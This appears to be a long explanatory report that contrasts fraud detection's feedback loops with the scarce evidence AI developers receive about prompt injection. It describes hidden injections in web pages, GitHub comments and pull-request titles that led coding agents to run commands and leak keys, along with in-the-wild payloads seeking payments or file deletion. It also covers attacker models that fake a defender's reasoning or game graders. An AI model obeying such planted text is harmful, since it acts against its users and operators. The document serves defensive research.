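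It is unclear how often Stripe now retrains its fraud models. *Stripe's AI Model Touted to Be More Effective Against Fraud* (Grant, 2025) reported that in May 2025 the company presented a "payments foundation model" trained on billions of transactions, so the two-hour figure belongs to an earlier design. The share of card testing that Stripe detected rose from 59% to 97% when it first used the new model for this, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*. Stripe's July 2026 product page, *Reduce fraud without adding unnecessary friction at checkout*, describes the models as "always improving" but gives no retraining interval. Yet Stripe's *Fraud prevention and risk management vendor RFP template* advises buyers of fraud software to ask every vendor how often it retrains and deploys its models.

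In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied, the company also usually retrains its classifier once a day. Investigators return labels throughout the day, and the company retrains in the evening, when it has enough of them. So the best-documented fraud detection systems retrain daily, on labels that are mostly days or weeks old.

### What quick analyst checks are worth

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tested how a fraud model should combine a few recent labels with many delayed ones. They used two sets of online payments by European cardholders, 21.8 million from September 2013 to January 2014 and 54.8 million from August 2014 to May 2015. About 0.2% of the payments were fraudulent.

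The experiment replayed the payments day by day. The classifier ranked each day's payments, and simulated investigators checked the 100 cards that looked riskiest. The classifier got the labels for those cards at once and the rest a week later, and it retrained overnight. All versions of the classifier were random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, but they were trained on different data.

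The main measure was alert precision, the share of alerted payments that were fraudulent. The table also gives the area under the curve (AUC), for which higher is better. The TREC spam tests used one minus AUC as their error measure.

| Training data | Alert precision, 2013 set | Alert precision, 2014–15 set | AUC, 2014–15 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst checks and late labels, in two classifiers with averaged scores | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
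| Analyst checks only | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| All payments of the last week, with every label known at once (impossible in practice) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Analyst checks and late labels, pooled in one classifier | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Late labels only | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.94 |

The best approach trained one classifier on the analysts' labels and another on the late labels, then averaged their scores. Training a single classifier on both kinds of label did much worse, because the late labels vastly outnumber the analysts' and leave them little influence. The analysts' labels also cover only payments that looked suspicious, so a classifier trained on them learns to tell real fraud from false alarms among risky payments. Its low AUC shows that it ranks ordinary purchases poorly, but this matters little because analysts check only the highest-ranked payments.

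The impossible classifier, which had every label at once, helps to separate the effect of delay from the effect of selection. Its payments were a week fresher than those of the classifier that learned only from late labels, and its alert precision was 0.06 to 0.08 higher, so a week's delay lowered precision by roughly that much. It still did worse than a classifier trained on the analysts' checks, so the analysts' labels added more than freshness alone.

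To test the value of frequent retraining, the researchers lengthened the label delay to 15 days and added a classifier that they trained once and never updated. They measured the share of the 100 checked cards that had really been defrauded, which is lower than alert precision because one stolen card often causes several alerts. On the 2014–15 data, the frozen classifier scored 0.23, daily retraining on late labels scored 0.24, and adding a separate classifier trained on analyst checks raised the score to 0.38. On the 2013 data, the figures were 0.20, 0.24 and 0.38. Daily retraining alone helped little in this test, and most of the gain came from the fresh labels on risky payments.

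The combined system's score on the 2013 data also rose, from 0.40 to 0.48, when investigators could check 300 cards a day instead of 100. This score is a version of the card measure that adjusts for days with few defrauded cards. A company can weigh the gain against the wages of more investigators.

The researchers also tried to correct for the analysts' unrepresentative sample with importance weighting, a standard remedy that gives more weight to the kinds of payment that rarely enter the sample. This made the analyst-trained classifier worse, with alert precision falling from 0.73 to 0.68 on the later data and to 0.59 on the earlier data. The riskiest payments are the most likely to be in the sample, so the method gave the least weight to the most important examples.

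These results come from replayed payments and from fraud more than ten years old, and daily precision varied a lot with the number of frauds. Real thieves would also have reacted to the better classifier. But a recent test supports the finding on delay. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), Parreira and Prati (2026) tried seven lengths of delay on eleven datasets and found that measured performance fell as the delay grew.

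Investigators might learn more if they checked some payments that the model is unsure about, as the Tufts spam filter did with its quota of labels. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (2015), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues thought companies wouldn't accept this, because every call about a probably genuine payment replaces a call about a probable fraud. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) nevertheless added such a selection step to a similar system.

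### Why blocked payments have no label

If Radar had scored the thief's television purchase at 90, it would have blocked it. No money would have moved, so nobody would have disputed the payment, and Stripe would never have learned whether it had stopped a thief or an honest customer on holiday.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* explains that a defender's estimate of a model's performance is merely out of date when labels are late for reasons unrelated to the model, but biased when the model's own decisions determine which labels ever arrive. Waiting doesn't correct that bias.

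The bias carries over into the next model. Manapat describes a team that trains a model, uses it to block payments for a year, and then trains a new one the same way. The new model is much worse because the old one had blocked the most obvious fraud, leaving hardly any of it in the new training data. Manapat says fraudsters also adapt, but he doesn't think that explains such a large drop. Senthil Nathan says new models would "forget" how to detect the blocked fraud. If the company deployed only the new model, that fraud would succeed again.

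Stripe's remedy is to let through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise block and see which are fraudulent. Manapat illustrates this with made-up numbers. Out of a million payments, 900,000 score below the blocking threshold and go through, and 10,000 of these turn out to be fraudulent. Of the 100,000 that score above it, the system blocks 95,000 and lets a random 5,000 (5%) through, and 4,000 of these turn out to be fraudulent.

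The 5,000 payments are a fair sample of everything above the threshold, so the model's precision, the share of high-scoring payments that are fraudulent, is about 80%. Each sampled payment represents 20, so the model would have caught about 80,000 frauds. It missed 10,000, so its recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or about 89%. Without the sample, Stripe would have seen only the 10,000 frauds that the model missed. Because each sampled payment represents 20, it gets a weight of 20 when Stripe trains the next model, while ordinary payments get a weight of 1.

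The sample is expensive, because in this example 4,000 thieves got their goods. It also wastes money on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent and teach the company little. Manapat therefore recommends a chance of approval that falls as the score rises. A payment just above the threshold might often go through, and one with the highest score perhaps once in 1,000 or 10,000 times. If payment *i* had a chance *p*<sub>i</sub> of going through, its weight is 1/*p*<sub>i</sub>, and the estimated total of frauds is

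*F* = Σ *y*<sub>i</sub> / *p*<sub>i</sub>

where the sum covers every payment that went through, and *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a fraud and 0 otherwise. A payment with a one in five chance counts as five. The estimate is right on average, but a single payment with a one in 1,000 chance counts as 1,000, so a few lucky approvals can swing the result. A company that lets more fraud through gets a steadier estimate and pays for it in losses.

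Stripe still does something similar, according to its current documentation. It changes the reported risk score for a small subset of payments to measure its models and collect data for later ones.

Merchants can also tell Stripe about wrongly blocked customers by adding them to an allow list. But people can fake complaints, much as spammers can click "Not Spam". Jacob Witt of Cursor, which sells an AI programming tool, gave an example in the 2026 panel *How AI changes the fight against fraud* (Witt, Bakouch and Meltzer). Cursor didn't charge for requests that ended in an error, and it counted cancelled requests as errors, so users learned to cancel just before the end and keep the code without paying. When Cursor closed the loophole, convincing protests filled its forum for two days, and it almost reversed the decision. The staff then realized that only somebody who had exploited the rule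 repeatedly would have known that cancelled requests were free. Witt concluded that bots had written many of the complaints.

### Pooling signals across merchants

If 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent, a shop with 1,000 payments a month sees about one fraud a month. That is too few to train a useful model, and the shop would learn of each new method only by losing money to it. Stripe trains on payments to all of its merchants, which came to $1.9 trillion in 2025, according to its page *Stop fraud without stopping growth*. Stripe also claims there that a charge has a 92% likelihood of coming from a card it has seen before.

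Pooling also gives the model better information at the moment of payment. Suppose a thief using one internet address tests 200 stolen card numbers with one small purchase at each of 200 shops. Each shop sees only one ordinary order, but the processor sees 200 cards linked to the same address. Radar uses the number of cards linked to an address as one of its signals.

Such counts can change with every payment, so they partly make up for late labels. A model trained last night on two-month-old frauds can still react to a card that banks have declined six times this morning, because it has already learned that repeated declines are a sign of fraud. Email reputation scores work in the same way. The model will do worse against a new method that doesn't affect the counts, and then it needs new labels.

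A pooled model may fit an unusual business badly. A burst of purchases at 3 a.m. might be normal for a ticket seller but suspicious for a furniture shop. Since Radar 2.0, Stripe has dealt with this by training several models for a business each day and using the one that performs best. More recently, it has offered larger customers custom models that combine Stripe's network data with the customer's own data, such as a buyer's loyalty status.

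### Rules that cover the gap

When a new kind of fraud starts, companies' analysts write rules to catch it without waiting for chargebacks. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe two types. A blocking rule stops a payment outright, such as any online payment to an unsecured website. It has to be very precise because it acts before anyone has looked at the card's history. A scoring rule runs afterwards and only raises an alert. For example, it might assign a fraud score of 0.95 if a card pays on two continents within an hour.

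An analyst can write a rule after recognizing a pattern in a handful of cases, but the model needs many labeled examples. The analyst can also use evidence that arrives before any dispute. Stripe's fraud management guide gives an invented example of a shop that sells gift cards. Between 25 and 27 August, the number of gift card charges per day rises from 521 to 5,701, and banks decline a growing number of payments from one card brand. The 30-day average dispute rate rises only from 0.05% to 0.12% over the same days, so the extra charges and declines reveal the fraud first.

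The analysts then compare several possible rules and choose one that seems to catch the extra payments without affecting regular customers. In the example, the shop blocks prepaid cards of that brand if a guest customer spends more than $20 and has made more than two charges within an hour. Before switching the rule on, the analysts can backtest it by running it on past payments to see which it would have stopped. If they are still unsure, they can have the rule send payments to a reviewer instead of blocking them. By July 2026 Stripe also let merchants write rules in plain language and sent them alerts when fraud patterns shifted.

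The whole process could fit into a day, or a few hours in an emergency, though Stripe's guide doesn't include a timeline. Rules have weaknesses that a retrained model can later make up for. They catch only methods that an analyst already understands, they usually use just a few features, and they vary from expert to expert. Thieves can also avoid a rule by staying within its threshold, such as a limit of two charges an hour.

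Old rules also pile up. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note that investigators have to remove rules that raise too many false alarms, and Stripe advises merchants to have few enough rules to test and monitor each one separately. Witt estimated that Cursor had more than 200 Radar rules, which it used largely to screen people who signed up for free accounts.

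## What evidence of prompt injection reaches AI developers

Payment processors eventually receive chargebacks and can train their next models on them. Prompt injection has no equivalent reporting route from the victim to the model's developer. The victim may not know that anything happened. If she finds out, she will probably call her bank or IT department first, and the developer may no longer have the records needed to explain what went wrong.

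### Why victims rarely complain

Attackers usually hide the planted text from people, for example by writing it in white on a white background, setting the font size to zero, or putting it in parts of a page that browsers don't display. The model often receives the text anyway, because the software that fetches the page passes on its underlying text or code. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that the security researcher Aonan Guan demonstrated this on GitHub, a site for storing and discussing code, by putting instructions in a comment that GitHub doesn't display. A developer who assigned the task to GitHub's Copilot agent would have seen an ordinary request, while the agent read the hidden instructions and followed them.

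The agent's answer may not reveal the attack either. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) defines a covert success as an injection that the agent obeys without leaving any trace of it in the final response to the user. The study found that covert success depends on whether the agent returns to the user's task afterwards. A user who asked for a summary and received a good one has little reason to look further. Injections that the researchers designed to succeed covertly had the highest rate of covert success on all four models in the study. Each simulated task consisted of a single request, so users in longer conversations might still notice the attack later.

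The agent's action also looks like the user's own. A thief with a stolen card number may leave clues, such as an internet address in the wrong country. An agent in the victim's browser pays from her usual address, with her saved card, on a site where she is logged in, so most of the signals that a fraud model uses would look normal. If the agent sends an email or deletes a file, the mail server or storage service records that her account did it. If she disputes a payment and wins, the shop and the processor learn of the fraud through the chargeback, but nobody has to tell the model's developer.

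### Who holds the records

Another of Guan's attacks shows how scattered the evidence can be. Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, for security flaws. Guan wrote an injection into the title of a pull request. The agent ran the commands in it and posted the output, including secret keys, in a public comment.

If a criminal did this to a real project, four parties would each hold part of the record. GitHub would have the title and the comment. The project's owner, whose automated workflow runs the agent, would have a log of the commands. Anthropic would have the text the agent sent to the model and the model's replies. The company whose service accepts the stolen key would see a login with a valid key. An investigator with all four records could reconstruct the attack in minutes. With only its own record, Anthropic would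 see a model asking to run some commands during a security review, which is normal.

The records are less scattered when one company runs more of the system. OpenAI makes both the Atlas browser and the model inside it, so it can connect a page the agent read with the action that followed. Google stores the emails Gemini reads in Gmail and runs both the assistant and the model. But when a business builds its own assistant on another company's model, the business has the users' requests and complaints, while the model's developer sees only the text that passes through the model.

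### What developers may keep

Contracts often limit how the developer can use even that text. Businesses commonly buy model access on terms that forbid the developer from training on their content. Typically, the developer may store prompts for a few weeks to look for abuse and then must delete them. Some customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the developer stores nothing once the model has answered. They have good reason to, since their prompts can contain contracts, medical notes or unreleased code.

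Early deletion is a problem when the evidence arrives late. If a developer deletes prompts after 30 days and a customer discovers a stolen key after 45, the customer can report the theft, but the developer no longer has the text that caused it. Stripe still has the details of a payment when the dispute arrives two months later. A developer that retains no prompts also can't run an improved detector over last week's traffic, the way Microsoft's purge rechecks the last 48 hours of email. It could still screen each request as it arrives and count detections, but it couldn't use those counts as training examples.

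Privacy law also limits the evidence AI developers can use. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf may act only on the customer's documented instructions, so an AI developer in that position can't decide by itself to train on the customer's emails. The emails also contain information about people who have never dealt with the developer. However, the GDPR recognizes network security as a legitimate reason to process data, and a developer could store only the injected sentences from an email. Email providers are subject to the same law, but they already store the mail, and a user who presses "report spam" chooses to hand over the message.

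### Scans of the public web

Because there are so few complaints to count, researchers have searched for planted instructions directly. In April 2026 Google described a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages every month. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of one snapshot from the same archive and published much more detail than Google. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported what the company had found in its own telemetry.

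| | Google | Khodayari and colleagues | Unit 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl | 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 snapshot, plus 3,346 results from two search engines for internet-connected servers | Web pages in the company's telemetry |
| Method | Phrase search, then classification by Gemini, then human review | Search for 3,963 phrases, then human review | Detection and classification by Unit 42 |
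| Published result | Malicious cases up 32% from November 2025 to February 2026, no totals | 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages | 22 techniques and percentage shares, no totals |
| Blind spots | Most social media, uncommon wording | Pages behind logins, text shown only to AI agents, images, unfamiliar wording, other languages | Which techniques succeed |

False positives were the main difficulty in Google's search. Its researchers first looked for phrases such as "if you are an AI", but most of the matches were harmless passages from research papers, blog posts and security articles that quote injections to explain them. Because an article about an attack can contain the same words as the attack, Google had Gemini judge whether each passage belonged to the document around it or seemed out of place. Staff then checked the results by hand.

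Of the 27,860 matches that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl, only 12,075, or 43%, were real injections. Unit 42's own article would also be hard for a scanner to classify, because it opens with a note that tells AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands quoted in it. The note is itself an instruction to machines, though Unit 42 wrote it to protect them. A guard classifier trained on raw phrase matches would learn to block articles about computer security, and defenders are the people most likely to ask an assistant about such articles.

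### What the planted text asks for

Most of the injected text found in these studies has little to do with crime. Google found pranks, such as an invisible instruction to change the assistant's tone, and attempts by businesses to get AI assistants to recommend them. Some site owners wanted to keep AI agents away, and one lured them to a page that never finishes loading. Few injections tried to steal data, and the example Google gave came from a website author running an experiment. Several pages told assistants to delete all the files on the user's computer, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the data theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025.

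Khodayari and colleagues classified injections by purpose, and an injection could have more than one. The largest group, 8,894 injections, was meant to disrupt the AI system, mostly by telling it to produce rubbish such as random numbers. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work, and 3,096 were meant to identify bots, for example by asking any AI to include a certain word in its reply. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets. Site operators had placed 78% of the injections on their own sites.

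Some hidden instructions aren't attacks, which complicates labeling. A hidden request not to train on a photographer's pictures looks like an injection, since it addresses the model and the user can't see it, but it doesn't attack the user. Developers of fraud models can label a payment using the cardholder's report of whether she made it, but developers defending against prompt injection have to decide which instructions count as attacks. One developer might treat a request as an attack while another sees it as a site owner's legitimate wish.

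Planted text is also rare and repetitive. The 9,676 affected pages in Common Crawl amount to about 8 in every million, and 54 templates account for 95% of the injections in the study. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that defenders could gain a lot by targeting those templates. That may be too optimistic, because the researchers searched for known phrases and variations on them. The search would miss attackers who avoided those phrases, so part of the repetition may come from the search method. The researchers call their figures a lower bound.

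The studies differ on how often attackers hide the text. Khodayari and colleagues classify about 87% of their injections as invisible to users, while Unit 42 reports that the most common delivery method (37.8%) was plain visible text, for example in a page's footer. This may be partly because about half of the injections in the academic study were in HTTP headers, technical information that servers send with a page and browsers don't show.

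### Whether the threat is growing

Google's 32% rise in malicious cases covers three months. At that rate, the number would triple in a year. But Google doesn't give totals, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also doesn't say whether it allowed for differences in the size of the snapshots, which vary between 2 and 3 billion pages.

Unit 42 found the most elaborate attempt, which it first reported in December 2025. A page advertising "military glasses" at a fake discount contained 24 injections, all meant to make an AI ad checker approve the page. The attackers disguised each one differently, using methods such as tiny text, encoded text and several languages, and labeled some of the disguises in the code. They seem to have been testing which disguises would get through. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad checker in real use.

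Later reports suggest criminal use of prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes findings by the security company Forcepoint, including complete instructions for an AI agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August criminals were developing tools for these attacks.

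These reports may partly describe the same pages, so adding their findings together would be a mistake. Unit 42 had also found an instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, and both companies describe a page whose hidden metadata directs agents to a Stripe donation link. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint's researchers thought the same templates on several domains suggested organized tooling.

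It is also hard to tell how fast the planted text changes. Khodayari and colleagues started with pages that contained an injection in October 2025 and looked up older copies in the Internet Archive. Of the copies from three months earlier, 93% already contained an injection, as did 66% of those from a year earlier. The sample excludes pages whose owners had already removed an injection, so it can make injections seem to last longer than they do. By this measure, injections change far more slowly than a spam campaign, and a defender could take months to respond and still face the same text. When the researchers reopened pages in January 2026, about a third of the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements had disappeared.

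### From planted text to successful attacks

All of these studies count planted instructions without measuring how many succeeded. An injection succeeds only if an agent reads the page and follows the text, and any safeguards around the agent fail. Unit 42 writes that it has "limited defensive visibility" into which techniques work, so it rates each attack by what the attacker wanted. Its finding that 14.2% of the cases aimed at destroying data therefore doesn't show how often data was destroyed.

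To estimate how often models follow injections, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different ones from their collection and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them. They supplied each page in four formats, from plain text to the server's raw response. The models followed the injection in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models given plain text did so 8% of the time, compared with 0.6% for closed-source commercial models across all formats. These low rates partly reflect failed runs, since about a quarter of those with the raw response ended in an error, mainly because the page was too long for the model. The test covered only summaries, so it doesn't show whether an agent with access to email or payments would have acted on the injections.

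Even if agents rarely obey planted instructions, there could be many victims but few reports. Suppose agents read planted pages 10,000 times and obey 0.6% of the time, resulting in 60 successful injections. If one victim in ten notices, and one in ten of those tells the model's developer, the developer will probably hear of one case or none. These rates are invented, but they would have to be very different to match the spam example, in which 10,000 copies of the parcel notice produced 4,000 reports.

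The models' own responses are a more plentiful source. In the same experiment, closed-source models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs. In six runs, a model recognized the injection and obeyed it anyway. A developer could log each time a model points out an injection, but the logs would consist mostly of attacks that the model already recognizes, so, like chargebacks, they would be a biased sample.

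A defender sees much more when its own system is the target. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) describes such a case. Cloudflare runs customers' programs on its network and uses AI models to look for malicious ones. In March 2026 its researchers found programs with comments telling any AI reader that the code was safe. Cloudflare had the planted text, the model's verdict and the program, so its staff could determine whether the program was malicious.

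To measure the effect, they added such comments to 100 programs that they knew to be malicious or abusive and tested seven models with 18,400 requests. For the most vulnerable model, 20 comments cut the detection rate from 90% to 67%. Across all models, detection was lowest, at 53%, when the comments made up less than 1% of the file. With very large numbers of comments, detection rose again for some models. An AI developer would need to know what each user really wanted in order to run a similar check on live traffic.

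### Learning from users

Chat assistants commonly let users rate an answer with a thumbs up or down, but an injection takes effect in the steps before the answer. A more useful report button would appear next to a list of what the agent did, including the pages it opened and the messages it sent, and would send that part of the log to the developer. This would also ease the retention problem, because the user would be choosing to share the text. Users would still miss covert successes unless they read the list, and most would probably stop reading it after a week of ordinary entries.

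Gemini asks users for confirmation before risky actions, and their refusals could supply labels without this effort. A refusal may mean that the agent was following an injection, but users also refuse because they changed their minds or because the agent misunderstood them. A single refusal is therefore much weaker evidence of an injection than refusals by several users whose agents had read the same page.

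The following calculation uses the prevalence from the academic study, 8 pages per million, and two invented figures. Suppose users refuse 80% of actions that an injection caused and 2% of all others. Each refusal then makes an injection 40 times as likely relative to the alternative. If *k* different users' agents read the same page and all *k* users refuse the action that follows, the odds that the page contains an injection are

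odds = 0.000008 × 40<sup>*k*</sup>

The probability of an injection is about 0.03% after one refusal, 1.3% after two, 34% after three and 95% after four. A few refusals could therefore be enough to identify an injection, provided that they are independent. An analyst would have to rule out a shared cause, such as a confusing checkout page that might make everybody cancel.

The developer can do this only if it can connect refusals from different users to the same page. Stripe gets a similar benefit from pooling payments across merchants. Nobody can connect the refusals under zero retention, or when confirmations stay in the application maker's logs. Google presents its confirmations as a safeguard rather than as a source of labels.

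Undone actions provide similar evidence. A user who restores a deleted file or recalls an email may be repairing damage from an injection. These labels arrive later than refused confirmations and are even more ambiguous, because people often undo their own mistakes. But they can come from attacks that succeeded, whereas refused confirmations come from attacks that failed.

### Decoys

Email filtering companies use spam traps, and a developer could build an equivalent for agents. Because an injection takes effect only when an agent reads it, the decoys would have to be agents. The developer would run them for invented users, give each one its own fake passwords or keys, and send them to read web pages and emails. If somebody later tried one of the fake credentials, the developer would know that an attack had succeeded and which agent had leaked the credential.

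KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports on a large test of the same idea, used to detect theft from AI providers rather than prompt injection. The security company Dragos sent providers about two million prompts, each containing its own fake secrets. Dragos says attackers used secrets from prompts it had sent to three of the providers, in some cases even though it had requested zero data retention. The test suggests that a defender can plant and track fake secrets in very large numbers.

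Decoy agents would find injections slowly on the open web. An agent that read a million random pages would find about eight with an injection, and most of these would be pranks or requests to leave the content alone. Decoys would have to visit places where criminals expect useful agents, such as code projects and online shops. Attackers could also show injections only to agents that seem to belong to real customers.

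Some website owners already use decoys against AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 injections on 18 sites that told the agent to contact an outside address or otherwise reveal itself. When an agent obeys, the site owner's server records the visit, which gives the owner a confirmed example of a successful injection that the agent's developer may not have.

### Sharing between companies

Security companies have long exchanged lists of malicious websites and have begun to do the same for prompt injections. Unit 42 published the addresses of the sites it had found, along with payment links those sites used. It also shared its findings with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that use each other's findings to protect their customers. A list of addresses can reach customers quickly, but it covers only known pages, and the owner of a malicious page can move it to a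 new address.

Public advisories serve a similar purpose for software flaws, usually as entries in the CVE list, a catalog that gives each known flaw a number. Companies use programs that check their software against this catalog and warn them if they need to update. The Next Web reports that Guan received rewards from all three companies whose tools he attacked (Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent), but that none of them issued an advisory or a CVE number.

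Anthropic received a report of a prompt injection flaw in Claude Code in October 2025, rated it 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid $100. It then added to the security notes in its documentation. GitHub first called the problem a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, and later paid $500. SecurityWeek reported in *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* that Google paid $1,337 and that all three companies confirmed the findings.

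Guan told The Register, whose report ThreatCluster reproduces in part, that some users remain on a vulnerable version and "may never know they are vulnerable – or under attack". The claim that there were no advisories seems to be based on his account and The Register's reporting. Neither The Next Web nor SecurityWeek mentions any company disputing it.

The companies had some reason to hesitate to issue CVE entries. An entry normally tells users which version fixes the flaw, and there is no complete fix for a model's tendency to obey planted text. According to Guan, Anthropic's change blocked a single command, and the attack would still work in principle with different wording. Still, a warning would have helped users with older versions, and other developers could have tested their own agents against the same method.

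Developers' responses to reported flaws may be changing. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic issued several fixes and a CVE number for Claude Code after researchers presented further flaws in coding agents at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026.

### Duties to report incidents

Two AI laws require some developers to report incidents, but most prompt injections would fall below their thresholds. California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The term covers certain cases of stolen model weights or loss of control that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths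 or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so an injection that makes an agent send a stranger $5,000 would fall far below that threshold.

The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold for reporting. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The duty to report applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and to developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

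Unit 42 found a personal website with hidden instructions for AI systems to rate its owner "extremely qualified" for a job. Hiring systems are high-risk under the EU AI Act, but if one obeyed and gave the owner an undeserved interview, that would hardly count as a serious incident. An injection that leaked thousands of people's medical records would be more likely to count, because data protection is a fundamental right under EU law.

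The leak would also fall under the GDPR, which requires the organization responsible for the data to notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. But the law doesn't require the organization to send the planted text to the company that developed the model. All of these deadlines start only when somebody becomes aware of the incident, so they don't help uncover an injection that the victim, the application maker and the developer have all missed.

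## Generating attacks in-house when field reports are scarce

Developers who receive few reports of prompt injection can attack their own systems, a practice called red teaming, and learn from the attacks that work. Suppose a tester puts an email in a test inbox with instructions to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address, then asks the agent to summarize the inbox. If the agent sends the documents, the company has a labeled example, because the tester knows which text caused the action, what the user asked for and what the attacker wanted. An investigator of a real attack might have to piece this together from several companies' records. A program can check for the outgoing email within seconds, whereas developers of a fraud model may wait two months for a chargeback. Because the inbox is invented, no customer contract stops the company from storing the text and training on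 it.

People can write attacks by hand, and OpenAI says its teams have spent thousands of hours on prompt injection alone. But OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post about its newest attack program, argues that these manual exercises take a long time to design and run and can't produce enough varied attacks to train a model.

### A program that learns to attack

In December 2025 OpenAI described a language model it had trained to write prompt injections against the agent in its Atlas browser. This attacker model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on a task where it encounters the injected text. The simulator returns a full trace of the agent's private reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the trace to revise the injection and runs the simulation again, repeating this several times before it produces a final version. OpenAI trains the attacker by reinforcement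 learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward, and the reward depends on whether the attack succeeds.

The trace is useful because attacks rarely succeed. Chen, Zhang and Tramer explain in *Learning to Inject* that an injection either triggers the intended action or doesn't, and that randomly chosen text almost never does. If one draft in 10,000 works and the attacker submits 1,000 drafts between training updates, about nine updates in ten will have no success to reinforce. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) reports that direct training fails against strong defenses for this reason. With a trace, the attacker can also learn from a failure, for instance by seeing that the agent considered the instruction before rejecting it.

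This attacker generated the email that made the agent resign on its user's behalf. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, OpenAI says that since the security update the agent notices this injection and asks the user what to do. One repaired attack is little evidence of how well the method works, and OpenAI gave no success rates for its attacker before or after the update. OpenAI did write that the attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that the attacker had found strategies missing from OpenAI's human red teaming and from outside reports.

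### Training the attacker against several defenders

OpenAI published much more about a later attacker, GPT-Red, in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks train at the same time. The attacker earns a reward when an injection works, and the defenders earn one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. Once the defenders can resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another. The training took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent OpenAI production model, so few other organizations could repeat it.

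The researchers built the scenarios from tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models. Partway through a task, the attacker can change something an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email, one search result or a downloaded file. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the original content, and it can test a limited number of drafts on the defender.

Labels from such a system can still be wrong. An attacker rewarded for every success will look for ways to succeed without a real attack, for example by changing something an outsider couldn't reach. The system therefore checks submissions with ordinary code and language models, and gives no reward for invalid ones. In one published example of direct injection, the defender's instructions forbade emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic grader would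 count as a violation. Wallace and colleagues write that their attackers often exploit such ambiguous cases. A defender trained on many of them might learn to refuse harmless requests.

Another problem was that the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks in early experiments with only one defender. Training on near-copies would have taught the next model little. The researchers got more variety by using many defenders with different weaknesses. When they trained an attacker against nine models, the attacks it found for one model often failed against the others.

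Early in training, the attacker wrote simple commands to ignore previous instructions. Later it learned to imitate the defender's chain of thought, the notes a model writes before it acts. In one example, it planted a search result with realistic content followed by fake notes in the defender's style. In the notes, the attacker cited an invented policy and concluded that the defender should run a command that sent out simulated user data. The defender treated the notes as its own reasoning and ran the command.

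OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red was given a description of the agent and a simulation to practice on. It then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. Its attack used made-up data that labeled the message as coming from a trusted administrator.

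### Training a guard against an attacker

A much smaller team can use a similar method to train a guard classifier. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two guards, with about 0.8 billion and 2 billion weights, on two graphics processors. While the agent works, the guard checks a page's text and a screenshot for injections.

Red teaming produces only malicious examples, but a classifier also needs legitimate ones. A guard trained only on pop-up attacks, for example, might learn to block every pop-up. The researchers therefore had a language model write both malicious and harmless text for the same kinds of places on a page, such as pop-ups, banners and chat messages. The resulting set contains 86,783 malicious and 90,802 harmless examples.

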